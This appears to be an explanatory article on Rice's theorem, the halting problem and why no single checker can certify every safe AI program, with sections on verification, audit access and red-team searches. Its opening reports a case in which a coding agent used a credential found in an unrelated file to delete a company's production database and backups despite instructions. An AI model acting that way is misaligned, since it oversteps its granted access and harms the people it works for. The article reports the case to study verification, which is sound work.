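# Rice's theorem and the limits of certifying AI behaviour

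## Programs, properties and checkers

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems algorithms can solve. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. People who work on AI safety cite the theorem because they want to guarantee that an AI system will never perform a particular forbidden act, and the theorem seems to bear on whether they can.

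A case from April 2026 illustrates what the request might look like. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send the company's cloud provider a single command that deleted the production database and its backups. The provider later said that it had restored the data. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the company had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But an instruction is only one more input to the model. A guarantee would have to establish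 that the agent never sends the command, whatever files it reads and whatever errors it runs into.

The request must forbid something the agent itself does, such as sending a deletion command that no user has confirmed. Whether a command destroys anything of value depends on how the cloud provider has arranged its storage, and no one can learn that by inspecting the agent. In this case, the agent was trying to fix a problem in the test environment, but the storage it deleted held live data.

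*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) simplifies the problem further. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each program's code and decides whether it may run. No program may ever perform one particular operation, called opening the safe. The operation has a fixed meaning, and the environment never changes. These simplifications all favour the gatekeeper, so any remaining difficulty cannot come from vague rules or a changing environment.

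### Behaviour and text

A program is a finite text in some fixed language. A computer that follows the text on a given input either stops with an output or runs forever. For example, one program subtracts 2 from its input repeatedly until it reaches exactly 0, then outputs "even". On input 6 it stops after three subtractions. On input 7 it goes from 1 to −1 and runs forever. The program computes a function that has a value for every even number and no value for any odd one. Mathematicians call a function that may have gaps like these partial. Every program computes a partial function, though some of these functions have no gaps.

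An agent also acts while it runs, for example by sending commands or publishing text. For such programs, Pérez-Acle defines behaviour as the sequence of visible actions on each input, ending with the answer if there is one. This definition excludes internal steps and running time.

A semantic property depends only on what a program does, so if two programs behave identically on every input, either both have the property or neither does. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, gives two examples: that an agent accesses only approved APIs (the interfaces through which one piece of software calls another) and that an agent stays within its refund limit. Both properties are also non-trivial, meaning some programs have them and others don't. "Answers within one second" is not a semantic property, because two programs can give the same answers at different speeds.

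A syntactic property depends on how the program is written. One example is that the text contains an if-then-else statement. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives another, that the description of a machine has at most 100 states. Anyone can check either property by reading and counting, without running anything.

Certifying that a system never does something requires checking a semantic property, which concerns the program's behaviour, and a syntactic property that is easier to check is not a reliable substitute. For example, it is easy to check that a program's text does not contain the deletion command, but a program can pass that check and still assemble the command letter by letter while it runs. Another program can fail the check although it is harmless, because the command appears only in a branch that no input ever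 reaches.

### Waiting for a program to stop

Running a program and watching it can show that it stops, but can't show that it will run forever. However many steps it has already taken, it might stop at the next one.

A property of programs is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly outputs yes or no for every program. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every program that has it and never outputs yes for a program that lacks it. The procedure may run forever on programs that lack the property. (Textbooks call the corresponding sets computably enumerable or recognizable.) "Has at most 100 states" is decidable. "Stops on input 0" is confirmable, because one can run the program and output yes if it stops. It is not decidable, because deciding it is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable. An algorithm that always finishes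 with the right answer decides its question, however slow it is.

"Opens the safe at some point" is confirmable in the same way. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a terminating procedure can check. For a program that opens the safe, the certificate can simply be the number of the step at which the safe opens, which can be checked by running the program for that many steps. This check always finishes, but a search for a certificate may go on forever because there may be none to find.

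People want a program to have the property "never opens the safe", but this property is not confirmable. Pérez-Acle illustrates why with a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, tests whether each is the sum of two prime numbers, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not. The program never opens the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unresolved when he wrote. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so every test that is practical to run will find only good behaviour.

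A property is undecidable if no single method can determine, for every program, whether the program has it. People may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. For example, a mathematician might prove Goldbach's conjecture, and the proof would then certify that this program is safe. Many other programs are obviously safe, such as one that is only an instruction to do nothing forever.

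### Sound, complete and unknown

A checker is any procedure that takes a program and returns a verdict. For now, the only verdicts are "accept" and "reject", and the checker is meant to accept safe programs. It is sound if it never accepts an unsafe program and complete if it accepts every safe one. (*Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) defines both terms the same way, but for correct and incorrect programs.) Soundness matters to the people an unsafe program would hurt, and completeness matters to developers who need approval to run their safe programs.

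Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that rejects every program is sound, because it never accepts an unsafe one, and a checker that accepts every program is complete. Neither has to read the code. Knowing that a checker is sound is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know how many safe programs it accepts. *Intent-Driven Computing* points out that, by Rice's theorem, no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish for properties involving approved APIs or refund limits.

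If a checker has only two verdicts, "reject" can mean either that it found an input on which the program opens the safe or that it failed to prove that no such input exists. A developer needs to know which, because the first calls for a repair and the second perhaps only for a better checker or a simpler program. A third verdict, "unknown", lets a verifier, meaning a checker that backs its acceptances with proof, reserve "reject" for programs with a demonstrated violation. Pérez-Acle's idealised gatekeeper looks for evidence on both sides and keeps searching if it finds none. A practical tool stops at a time limit and returns "unknown".

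A checker that is allowed this third verdict can also avoid mistakes trivially, by answering "unknown" for every program. The operator must still decide what to do with the programs marked "unknown". If the operator runs them, they have in effect been accepted, and the checker's soundness gives no protection against the unsafe ones. If the operator blocks them all, some safe programs may be blocked as well.

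The research literature also uses "sound" and "complete" with other meanings, sometimes the opposite ones. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, the program-analysis researcher Yannis Smaragdakis attributes the confusion to different views of what a tool's output claims. A tool is sound if its claims are true. When a verifier passes a program, it claims that the program has no errors of a certain kind, so a sound verifier misses none of them. When a bug finder prints a warning, it claims that the bug is real, so a sound bug finder raises no false alarms but may miss any number of bugs. Smaragdakis therefore describes a sound verifier as a complete bug finder.

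A paper's field is also little help in telling which meaning of "soundness" it uses. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) follows the bug finder's usage, in which a tool is sound if its reports are valid and complete if it eventually reports every bug. Xie, Naik and colleagues also write about bug detection in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, but they use "soundness" to mean the ability to detect all errors of a given class.

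*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for every network in finite time. Completeness in this sense requires more than accepting every safe program, because the verifier also cannot answer "unknown" for an unsafe one. Since definitions vary between these papers, readers need to check what a positive result guarantees about the program in each.

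### Trained networks as programs

Neural networks are programs, as Albarghouthi (2021) states in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, so theory about programs applies to them even though nobody writes out the rules they follow. His smallest example is the function max(0, 2x + 1), which takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On input 3 it outputs 7, and on input −2 it outputs 0.

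Training sets the numbers in such a formula, here the 2 and the 1. A large language model has billions of these numbers, but they stay fixed once training ends, so the trained model is a program made of arithmetic, like any other program. If the developer resumes training, the numbers change and the result is a different program. The old certificate does not cover this new program unless someone shows that it carries over.

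Neural networks differ from other programs in where their text comes from. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the common view of them as programs that emerge from data, without a person directing the computation. This affects which properties people can specify. Albarghouthi notes that there is no mathematical definition of correctly recognising a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it. Narrower properties do have exact definitions. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions: if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not output "clear of conflict".

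Properties of this kind all require that, for every input x that meets some condition P, the output meets some condition Q. A single input that meets P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, which proves that the program lacks the property. A verifier has to determine whether the property holds for every input that meets P, whereas a tester checks it only for the inputs they try.

Albarghouthi's small network shows the difference between testing and verification. Suppose the claim is that the output stays below 2.5 for every x between −1 and 1. A tester tries −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and gets 0, 0, 1 and 2, so every test passes. But the claim is false, because x = 0.8 gives 2.6. A verifier can prove the weaker claim that the output never exceeds 3 on the same range. As x goes from −1 to 1, 2x + 1 goes from −1 to 3, so the output stays between 0 and 3. This calculation covers infinitely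 many inputs, which no list of test cases could do.

A verdict that covers all inputs still applies only to the particular program text that was checked. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verification may treat a network's arithmetic as exact while the software that runs it uses rounded floating-point numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructs networks whose deployed version differs from the full-precision version in ways that provably mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

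A verifier also needs to see the text. Auditors of AI systems distinguish kinds of access, and others have adopted the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access lets an evaluator send the system chosen inputs and study the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights (the trained numbers) and internal activations, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is partial, for instance when the evaluator can see the probabilities behind each output. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

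A semantic property by definition concerns a program's outward behaviour, but an evaluator with black-box access can observe that behaviour on only one input at a time, and so can generally ask only the tester's question. Only examining the program's internals offers any hope of covering all inputs together. White-box access therefore lets the evaluator ask the verifier's question, though it does not guarantee an answer. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the exact rule, all the code and unlimited time, and it still cannot certify every safe program.

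## Why no algorithm can decide how every program behaves

In 1936 Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops on a given input. Fifteen years later Rice showed that an algorithm for deciding almost any question about how programs behave, including whether they are safe, would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

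### Turing's proof

A program is text, so one program can take another program's text as input, as a virus scanner does. A program can also take its own text as input.

Suppose someone offers a program D that decides halting. D takes the text of a program p and an input x. It always stops, and it outputs "stops" if p stops on x and "runs forever" if p does not. Anyone who has D can use it to build another program, G, which takes a text p and does the following:

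1. Run D to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
2. If D outputs "stops", go round an empty loop forever.
3. If D outputs "runs forever", stop.

When G runs on its own text, step 1 uses D to predict whether that same run will stop. If D outputs "stops", G loops forever. If D outputs "runs forever", G stops. D always gives one of these two outputs, so its prediction is wrong. This argument holds however D works, so no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

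For example, let D run p on x for 1,000 steps, output "stops" if the run has ended by then, and output "runs forever" otherwise. When G runs on its own text, it begins by running D, which alone takes more than 1,000 steps. D therefore reaches its limit before the simulated run ends and outputs "runs forever", and then G stops. Raising the limit to a million steps doesn't help, because G runs D and so takes longer too.

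Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Imagine a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. The diagonal cells record what each program does with its own text. If D were always right, G would do the opposite of every diagonal cell, so its row would differ from every row in the table. But G is a program, so it must have a row. (Turing's own version concerned machines that are supposed to keep printing digits, and whether a given machine ever gets stuck. The version about stopping came later.)

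The proof relies on D always returning an answer. If D ran forever when given G, G would never get past step 1, so it would run forever too, and D would not have made a false prediction. The proof therefore doesn't rule out procedures that sometimes fail to return an answer, such as the one that confirms halting by running p on x.

No procedure can confirm that a run goes on forever in every case where it does. Suppose a procedure E eventually output "yes" for every run that goes on forever and never output "yes" for one that ends. Then anyone could alternate single steps of p and E until either p stopped or E output "yes". One of these would always happen, and it would show whether p halts. No procedure can decide halting, so E does not exist.

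### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Rice published the theorem from his dissertation in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. If a property of programs is semantic and non-trivial, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a decider for halting. Suppose a checker C always stops and is always right about whether a program has the property. Let N be a program that does nothing forever, whatever its input, and assume for the moment that N lacks the property. Because the property is non-trivial, some program Q has it.

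Now suppose that someone wants to know whether a program M stops on a particular input. They write that input into M's text, so that M needs no other, and then write a new program T. Given an input x, T does two things:

1. Run M, hide any visible actions it takes, and discard its result.
2. Run Q on x, and do and output whatever Q does and outputs.

If M stops, T reaches step 2 on every input and behaves exactly like Q, only later. If M never stops, T never leaves step 1 and behaves exactly like N. Since the property depends only on behaviour, T has it if and only if M stops. C's verdict on T therefore shows whether M stops.

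If N has the property, Q must instead be a program that lacks it. T is built in the same way, but it now has the property exactly when M never stops, so C's verdict has the opposite meaning.

Writing T only requires pasting the texts of M and Q into a template, and C always finishes by assumption. T itself might never finish, but nobody has to run it. Writing T and then running C on it would therefore decide halting for every M. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so C does not exist. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a reduction because it reduces deciding halting to checking the property.

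One example is the property of outputting 2x for every input x, which has nothing to do with M. N outputs nothing, so it lacks the property. Q can be the program that outputs 2x, in which case T runs M and then outputs 2x. T therefore has the property exactly when M stops. A checker that could tell whether any given program doubles its input would have to determine whether M stops.

Rice's theorem also applies to the property "behaves exactly like this program", where the program is one that people already trust. No algorithm can determine, for every proposed replacement, whether it behaves exactly like the trusted program. This holds whether the algorithm reads the replacement's code, runs it for a while or uses a trained model, because the proof relies only on the algorithm's outputs.

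### Running M and then opening the safe

When the property is "never opens the safe", N has it, since N never does anything. Q must therefore be a program that opens the safe, and the simplest one does so immediately. T becomes "run M, then open the safe". Pérez-Acle bases his result about prohibitions on T, and credits the construction to earlier researchers who used it in arguments about superintelligence.

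T is safe exactly when M never stops. This holds only if T isolates M's actions, since M could otherwise open the safe while running, making T unsafe whether or not M ever stopped. Pérez-Acle therefore assumes a programming environment in which one program can run a copy of another without the copy's operations affecting the outside world.

The program "run M, then open the safe" is safe exactly when M never stops. A checker that decided safety for every program would therefore decide halting, which no algorithm can do, so safety is undecidable. Safety is not confirmable either. A procedure that eventually answered "yes" for all safe programs, and only for those, could confirm that M runs forever whenever it does, and no procedure can do that for every M.

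A program "never opens the safe" if, for every number t, it has not opened the safe by step t. Anyone can check this condition for a single value of t, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it holds for all values of t.

Pérez-Acle extends the argument to any rule about visible behaviour that some programs obey and others break. The program that never does anything visible either obeys the rule or breaks it. Whichever it does, no procedure can confirm all the programs that do the same, because a program that has been silent so far may still be about to act. The silent program obeys a ban on opening the safe, so obedience to the ban is not confirmable. It breaks a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer, so violations of that rule are not confirmable. (Obedience to that rule is not confirmable either, which makes it harder to check than a ban.)

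### The Goldbach program

The Goldbach program has the form "run M, then open the safe". Here M searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it stops only if it finds one.

Each test in the search is simple. For 8, the program tries pairs of smaller numbers until it reaches 3 and 5, which are both prime. For 100, there are six such pairs, including 3 + 97 and 47 + 53. Each even number has only finitely many pairs to try, so every test finishes, but there are infinitely many even numbers to test.

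Pérez-Acle ran bounded tests on the Goldbach program. A bounded test runs a program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if the safe is still closed. He used limits of 10, 100 and so on up to a million steps, and the program passed every time. In the longest run it checked every even number up to 2,000,004. As a control, he wrote a program that opens the safe if it finds a square of at least one million. It found one at 1,000 squared and opened the safe at step 1,001. A test of 1,000 steps would have passed both programs, and no one could have told from the two records which was unsafe.

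Christian Goldbach proposed the conjecture in 1742, and it has still been neither proved nor disproved (Explaining Science, 2019, a blog post updated in November 2026).

### One program and every program

It is easy to write a program that resembles the Goldbach program but provably never opens the safe. One such program starts with n = 1, keeps adding 2, and opens the safe if n is ever even. Like the Goldbach program, it runs forever, tests one number after another, and contains an instruction to open the safe. But n starts odd, and adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, so n is never even and the safe stays closed however long the program runs.

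Other programs need much harder proofs. Suppose a program opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count, so 12 has three: 2, 2 and 3.) A prime has one prime factor, so this program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but it might be safe even if the conjecture is false. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved that all sufficiently large even numbers are sums of this kind, assuming another conjecture, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has since proved the statement for every even number above 2 without that assumption, and the proof has passed the proof checker Lean. The program is therefore safe, although it differs from the uncertified Goldbach program only in the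 kind of number it looks for.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, also corresponds to a program of this type. Mathematicians had long known that it is equivalent to an inequality that a computer can test for one whole number at a time, so a short program can go through the whole numbers and open the safe if the inequality ever fails. Nobody could certify that program until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files of the Lean proof, about 17 million lines, and checking its steps with two independently written programs, which found no errors. Together with a proof of the equivalence, those files are a certificate for the program, though they are far longer than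 the program.

None of these proofs conflicts with Rice's theorem, which rules out a single method that works for all programs. Every method fails on some program, but some other method succeeds on that program. For example, if one checker accepts every program and another rejects every program, one of them gives the right verdict on any given program. One of them is right about the Goldbach program, although nobody knows which. A checker could also handle any finite list of programs by storing the right verdict for each. Undecidability arises only when a single checker has to handle infinitely many programs.

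### What the theorem assumes

Rice's theorem has four premises: the programs can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory; the property is semantic; the property is non-trivial; and one checker must be right about every program. Dropping any of these breaks the proof, though the remaining problem may still be hard or even undecidable.

A limit on memory makes safety decidable. If a program has m bits of memory, including the record of its place in the code, and receives no further input, it can be in at most 2<sup>m</sup> states. After 2<sup>m</sup> steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, from which it will repeat the same cycle forever. If the safe is still closed by then, it will stay closed. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 deterministic models with three states exactly, and found 1,850 safe and 894 unsafe. Turing's argument doesn't apply to bounded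 programs if D may use more memory than the programs it judges. G contains D, so it needs at least as much memory as D and is not one of those programs. But running a program for 2<sup>m</sup> steps soon becomes impractical as m grows. With only 300 bits of memory, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Safety remains undecidable even if every program is required to stop. For example, a program could take a number n, run M for n steps with M's actions hidden, and open the safe if M has stopped by then. This program finishes on every input, but it keeps the safe closed on all inputs exactly when M never stops. A checker that could decide safety for all programs of this kind would therefore again decide halting. To avoid this, the developer must also limit the inputs.

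If the property is not semantic, T can behave exactly like Q and still get a different verdict, because its text is different. The proof then fails, and many such properties are decidable. For example, a checker can find out whether a program stops on input 0 within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. Other properties that depend on the text are undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches its last line. Two programs can behave identically even if only one of them reaches its last line, so this property is not semantic and Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. But T can be written with its last line just after M, so that it reaches that line only if M halts. A checker for this property would then decide halting.

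A checker can decide a trivial property without examining the program, because the answer is the same for every program. "Correctly decides halting for every program" is trivial because Turing proved that no program has this property. Engineers can also make a useful property trivial by changing what programs are able to do. If the environment provides no way to open the safe, every program that runs in it keeps the safe closed. The guarantee then depends on the environment, and someone has to verify that it provides no way to open the safe.

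The remaining premise is that one checker must be right about every program. Letting the checker toss coins and sometimes err doesn't make the problem decidable. Pérez-Acle notes that if a randomised checker gave the right verdict on every program with probability at least two thirds, an ordinary algorithm could do the same job with certainty. It would simulate the checker on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses until one verdict had more than half of the total probability. That verdict would have to be right.

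Restricting the collection of programs can make it possible to test them all correctly. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language, limited to two memory registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program opened the safe by step 6, so an eight-step test classifies them all correctly. The Goldbach program needs more than four instructions, and nobody knows of a test length that would settle whether it is safe.

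## Why termination on every input is harder to certify than safety

Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe. But when a program never answers one of its inputs, an observer can't tell whether the run will never end or just needs more time. This makes "answers every input" harder to check than "never opens the safe". Logicians can measure the difference by counting how often each requirement switches between "for every" and "there is".

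### Three requirements

The ban on opening the safe means that, for every step t, the program has not opened the safe by step t. Logicians call a statement like this, "for all t, a checkable fact holds", a Pi-1 statement, written Π₁. Its denial, "there is a t for which the fact fails", is Sigma-1, written Σ₁. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the Π is used because "for all" works like an endless "and", which logicians once wrote as a product, and the Σ because "there is" works like an endless "or", which they wrote as a sum.

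Most programs take inputs, and a ban should cover all of them. It then requires that for every input x and every step t, the program has not opened the safe on x by step t. This condition is still Pi-1, since the two "for every"s count as one when a single number encodes both x and t. Someone looking for a violation can run the program on input 0 for one step, then on inputs 0 and 1 for two steps each, then on inputs 0, 1 and 2 for three steps each, and so on. If the program opens the safe on any input, this search will eventually find the violation.

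A program stops on input 0 if there is a step t by which it has stopped, and running the program confirms this. It stops on every input, and is called total, if for every input x there is a step t by which it has stopped on x. The two quantifiers don't merge, because they are of different kinds and t may depend on x. Statements of the form "for all x there is a y such that a checkable fact holds" are Pi-2, so adding "on every input" moves termination up to Pi-2 but leaves the ban at Pi-1. Pérez-Acle studies a close relative of totality, the duty to give every customer an answer eventually, which has the same form.

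His remaining requirement is confidentiality. A program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values. It is confidential if the sequence is the same for both secrets. The observer sees the values and their order but has no clock, and can't tell whether a silent program has stopped or is still working. Confidentiality is also Pi-2, because it requires that for every value published in either run, there is a step by which the other run has published the same value in the same position.

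The level depends on what the observer can see. If the observer has a clock, the property could require both runs to have published the same values by step t, for every t, which is only Pi-1. But a program would then fail if it published the same report slightly later for one secret than for the other.

### Searching for y

Deciding whether a program is total, meaning that it stops on every input, is at least as hard as deciding any Pi-2 statement. A Pi-2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R for any given numbers. For any such statement, we can write a program that, on input x, tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first y for which R(x, y) holds. Every check finishes, so the program stops on x exactly when a suitable y exists. It is therefore total exactly when the statement is true.

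For example, the twin prime conjecture is that above every number x there are two primes that differ by 2. The corresponding program takes x and searches for such a pair. On input 1,000 it stops at 1,019 and 1,021. If the conjecture were false, the program would search forever on some input, but nobody could establish this by watching it. The claim that the Goldbach program is safe is easier to refute, because a single counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would make the program open the safe.

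A problem is Pi-2-complete if it is Pi-2 and every other Pi-2 problem reduces to it. Totality, the problem of deciding whether a program halts on every input, is Pi-2-complete. *Degrees of Undecidability in Rewriting* (2009) gives the same classification for a stricter requirement, that a machine halt from every possible configuration, including those it would never reach from a normal start.

Suppose an oracle could correctly answer whether any ordinary program stops on a given input. Safety would then be decidable, but totality would not, so the two levels are distinct. To check a program for safety, one would write a second program that searches the first one's runs and stops if it finds an opened safe, then ask the oracle whether the second program stops. To check totality, one could ask the oracle about input 0, input 1 and so on, but there would always be more inputs to ask about. Pérez-Acle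 proves that no other use of the oracle would work either, because Turing's argument applies again to programs that can consult it.

A ban combined with a termination requirement is harder to check than the ban alone. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* considers programs that write other programs. If a checker can decide whether each output is safe, "this generator never produces an unsafe program" is Pi-1, and a search through the inputs will find any counterexample. Also requiring the generator to halt on every input makes the problem Pi-2-complete.

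People can still prove that a particular program is total, but as Alpern and Schneider point out in *Defining Liveness* (1985), they need a different kind of argument from the one used for safety. A safety proof uses an invariant, a fact that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the forbidden act. For the program that keeps adding 2, the invariant was "n is odd". A termination proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. If a program subtracts 2 from its input until the result is 0 or less, the number of subtractions left falls each time, and on input 101 the program stops after 51 subtractions. If the program stops only at exactly 0, no such quantity exists for odd inputs.

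### Two programs that depend on M

A procedure that could confirm every total program could also be used to confirm that a program M runs forever, which no procedure can do for every such M. Program A takes a number n and runs M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, A loops forever. Otherwise A outputs 0. A therefore halts on every input if M never stops, but only on inputs 0 to 999 if M stops at step 1,000. Since A is total exactly when M never stops, no procedure can confirm every total program.

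Program B shows that the non-total programs aren't confirmable either. It ignores its input, runs M, and outputs 0 if M stops. B is therefore non-total exactly when M never stops, so a procedure that confirmed all non-total programs would again confirm that M runs forever.

*Intro to (un)Computability via URMs* (Tourlakis, 2019) proves, without mentioning M, that the total programs are not confirmable. If they were, a procedure could list them all. Someone could then write a program that takes x, runs the x-th program on the list on input x, and adds 1 to the result. This program is total, so it must be on the list, say in position 50. On input 50 it would have to output one more than its own output, which is impossible.

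Two examples show how confidentiality can depend on whether another program, M, stops. The first program runs M and publishes the secret if M stops, so it is confidential exactly when M never stops. The second publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it runs M first and publishes 0 only if M stops. It leaks exactly when M never stops, because then 0 is published if the secret is 0 and nothing is published if it is 1. Other leaks are easier to prove. If a program's first published value is 5 for one secret and 7 for the other, two short runs are enough.

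Pérez-Acle's asymmetry theorem combines these results with the earlier ones about safety:

| Requirement | Level | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the safe | Pi-1 | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Terminates on every input | Pi-2 | No | No |
| Publishes the same values whatever the secret | Pi-2 | No | No |

The difference also appeared when he tested 2.2 million random programs for a fixed number of steps. Among the programs whose correct label he could establish, tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe ones. The confidentiality test ran each program with two different secrets and compared what the two runs had published by the step limit. It wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the confidential programs, depending on their length, and the error didn't shrink as he raised the limit from 64 to 4,096 steps. He examined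 the programs wrongly rejected at the longer limits and found that each published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead.

### What a finite record can settle

A record is a finite list of inputs with the program's output on each. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a property of a program's inputs and outputs is confirmable exactly when some procedure can list a possibly infinite set of records such that a program has the property if and only if it matches at least one of them. "Outputs 7 on some input" is confirmable because its records are "7 on input 0", "7 on input 1" and so on, but "outputs 7 on every input" is not, since no finite record covers every input.

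Opening the safe is an action, not an output, so the original theorem doesn't cover it. Pérez-Acle proved a counterpart for visible behaviour in 2026. His records contain the visible actions on finitely many inputs, in order, along with any answers.

Half of the proof is simple. Given a suitable list of records, a procedure can run a program on the inputs in each record and output "yes" when one matches. It alternates between records so that none holds up the others. The other half shows that every confirmable property must meet two conditions.

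First, if a property is confirmable, a program that has it can't lose it by visibly doing more. Suppose p has the property, but q, which does everything p does and more, lacks it. Someone could write a program that copies p while secretly running another program, M, and that carries on as q if M stops. This program would have the property exactly when M never stops. No general method can confirm that a program never stops, so the property could not be confirmable.

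Second, a finite part of a program's behaviour must be enough to give it the property. Suppose p has the property, but no program that shows only a finite part of p's behaviour has it. Someone could write a program that takes n and copies p, but does nothing further if M stops within n steps or at any time during the copying. If M stopped after 1,000 steps, the program would do nothing on inputs of 1,000 or more and would copy at most the first 1,000 steps of p on the others. That is only a finite part of p's behaviour, so this program too would have the property exactly when M never stopped.

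"Never opens the safe" fails the first condition because a program that has done nothing can go on to open the safe. "Leaves some input unanswered" fails it because a program that has answered nothing can go on to answer every input. "Leaks the secret" also fails it, because a program that has published something for one secret can stop leaking by publishing the same thing for the other. "Answers every input" meets the first condition but fails the second.

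The theorem implies that white-box access adds nothing to the list of confirmable properties. As Hoyrup (2015) puts it in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, the properties confirmable from a program's code are exactly those confirmable from its inputs and outputs alone. Reading the code can still help with individual programs, such as the one that keeps adding 2, which nobody could prove safe just by watching it.

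Even the general equivalence fails if all the programs considered are total. Hoyrup cites a 1958 example by Richard Friedberg of a property that is confirmable from the code of total programs but not from their outputs. Hoyrup then studies restricted languages in which every program terminates, and finds that the only extra information the code provides is a limit on the program's size. An evaluator who knows that the program is among the first million in the language can run the code-reading procedure on all of these candidates while discarding any whose outputs differ from the program's. Once every candidate has been discarded or confirmed, the unknown program must have the property.

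### Findings and clean records

A red team tries to make a system misbehave before others do. If it finds an input on which an agent sends a forbidden command, the input and the log form a finite record that nothing the agent does later can invalidate. The log of one deletion command at PocketOS was enough to show that the agent could send one. If the agent makes random choices, the record must include them so that others can replay the run. The record proves that the agent can send the command, but not that it is likely to.

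A red team that finds no violation hasn't proved a program safe, however skilled the team is. Kang and Kim consider an automated search in which a trained model proposes attacks and a checker tries each one, stopping after some computable number of attempts. They prove that any such search reports "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list those programs as exceptions, and the search would then decide safety. A better model finds more violations in the same number of attempts, but it can't make "no violation found" reliable for all programs.

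The problem remains even when the evaluation is restricted to one input. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent that asks a computer to run a tool and then requests a dangerous program. The tool corresponds to M in "run M, then open the safe". They prove that no procedure can list all the agents that are safe on a given input, even if each agent's model always finishes choosing its next action.

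Neither passing nor failing a test settles whether a system meets a duty such as "every complaint eventually gets a reply". A complaint that has waited a week might get its reply tomorrow, and the next complaint might go unanswered even after a million have been answered. Alpern and Schneider call requirements that something good eventually happens liveness properties, and define them by the fact that the good thing could still happen whatever has happened so far. A violation of a safety property, by contrast, happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone.

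### Adding a deadline

If a system must answer every input within T steps, one late answer is enough to refute the requirement. The deadline replaces "there is a step t" with a fixed number, which lowers the requirement from Pi-2 to Pi-1. Henzinger observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) that a requirement to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of a safety property.

Compliance also becomes decidable if the duty covers only finitely many inputs, because a checker can run the program on each of them for T steps, though this may take a long time. The inputs don't always need an explicit limit. Franco and Gershenson use machines that read their input one symbol at a time and so can read at most T symbols in T steps. Testing such a machine on every input of up to T symbols also settles what it does within T steps on longer inputs.

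But the deadline also changes which programs comply. A program that always answers at step T + 1 meets the original duty but breaks the new one. If the new duty covers only the first N inputs, a program can comply and still run forever on a later input. A time limit also weakens a ban, since a program can pass even if it opens the safe just after step T.

The new requirement depends on a program's speed, so it is no longer semantic and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. A checker that decides whether a program meets this requirement does not decide whether it meets the original one.

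Pérez-Acle suggests that rule writers can sometimes avoid this exchange by requiring a visible event instead. "Calls the audit hook on input 0" can be confirmed without a deadline, because a finite run that reaches the call proves compliance, whatever the program does afterwards. Requiring the same call on every input would make the rule Pi-2 again.

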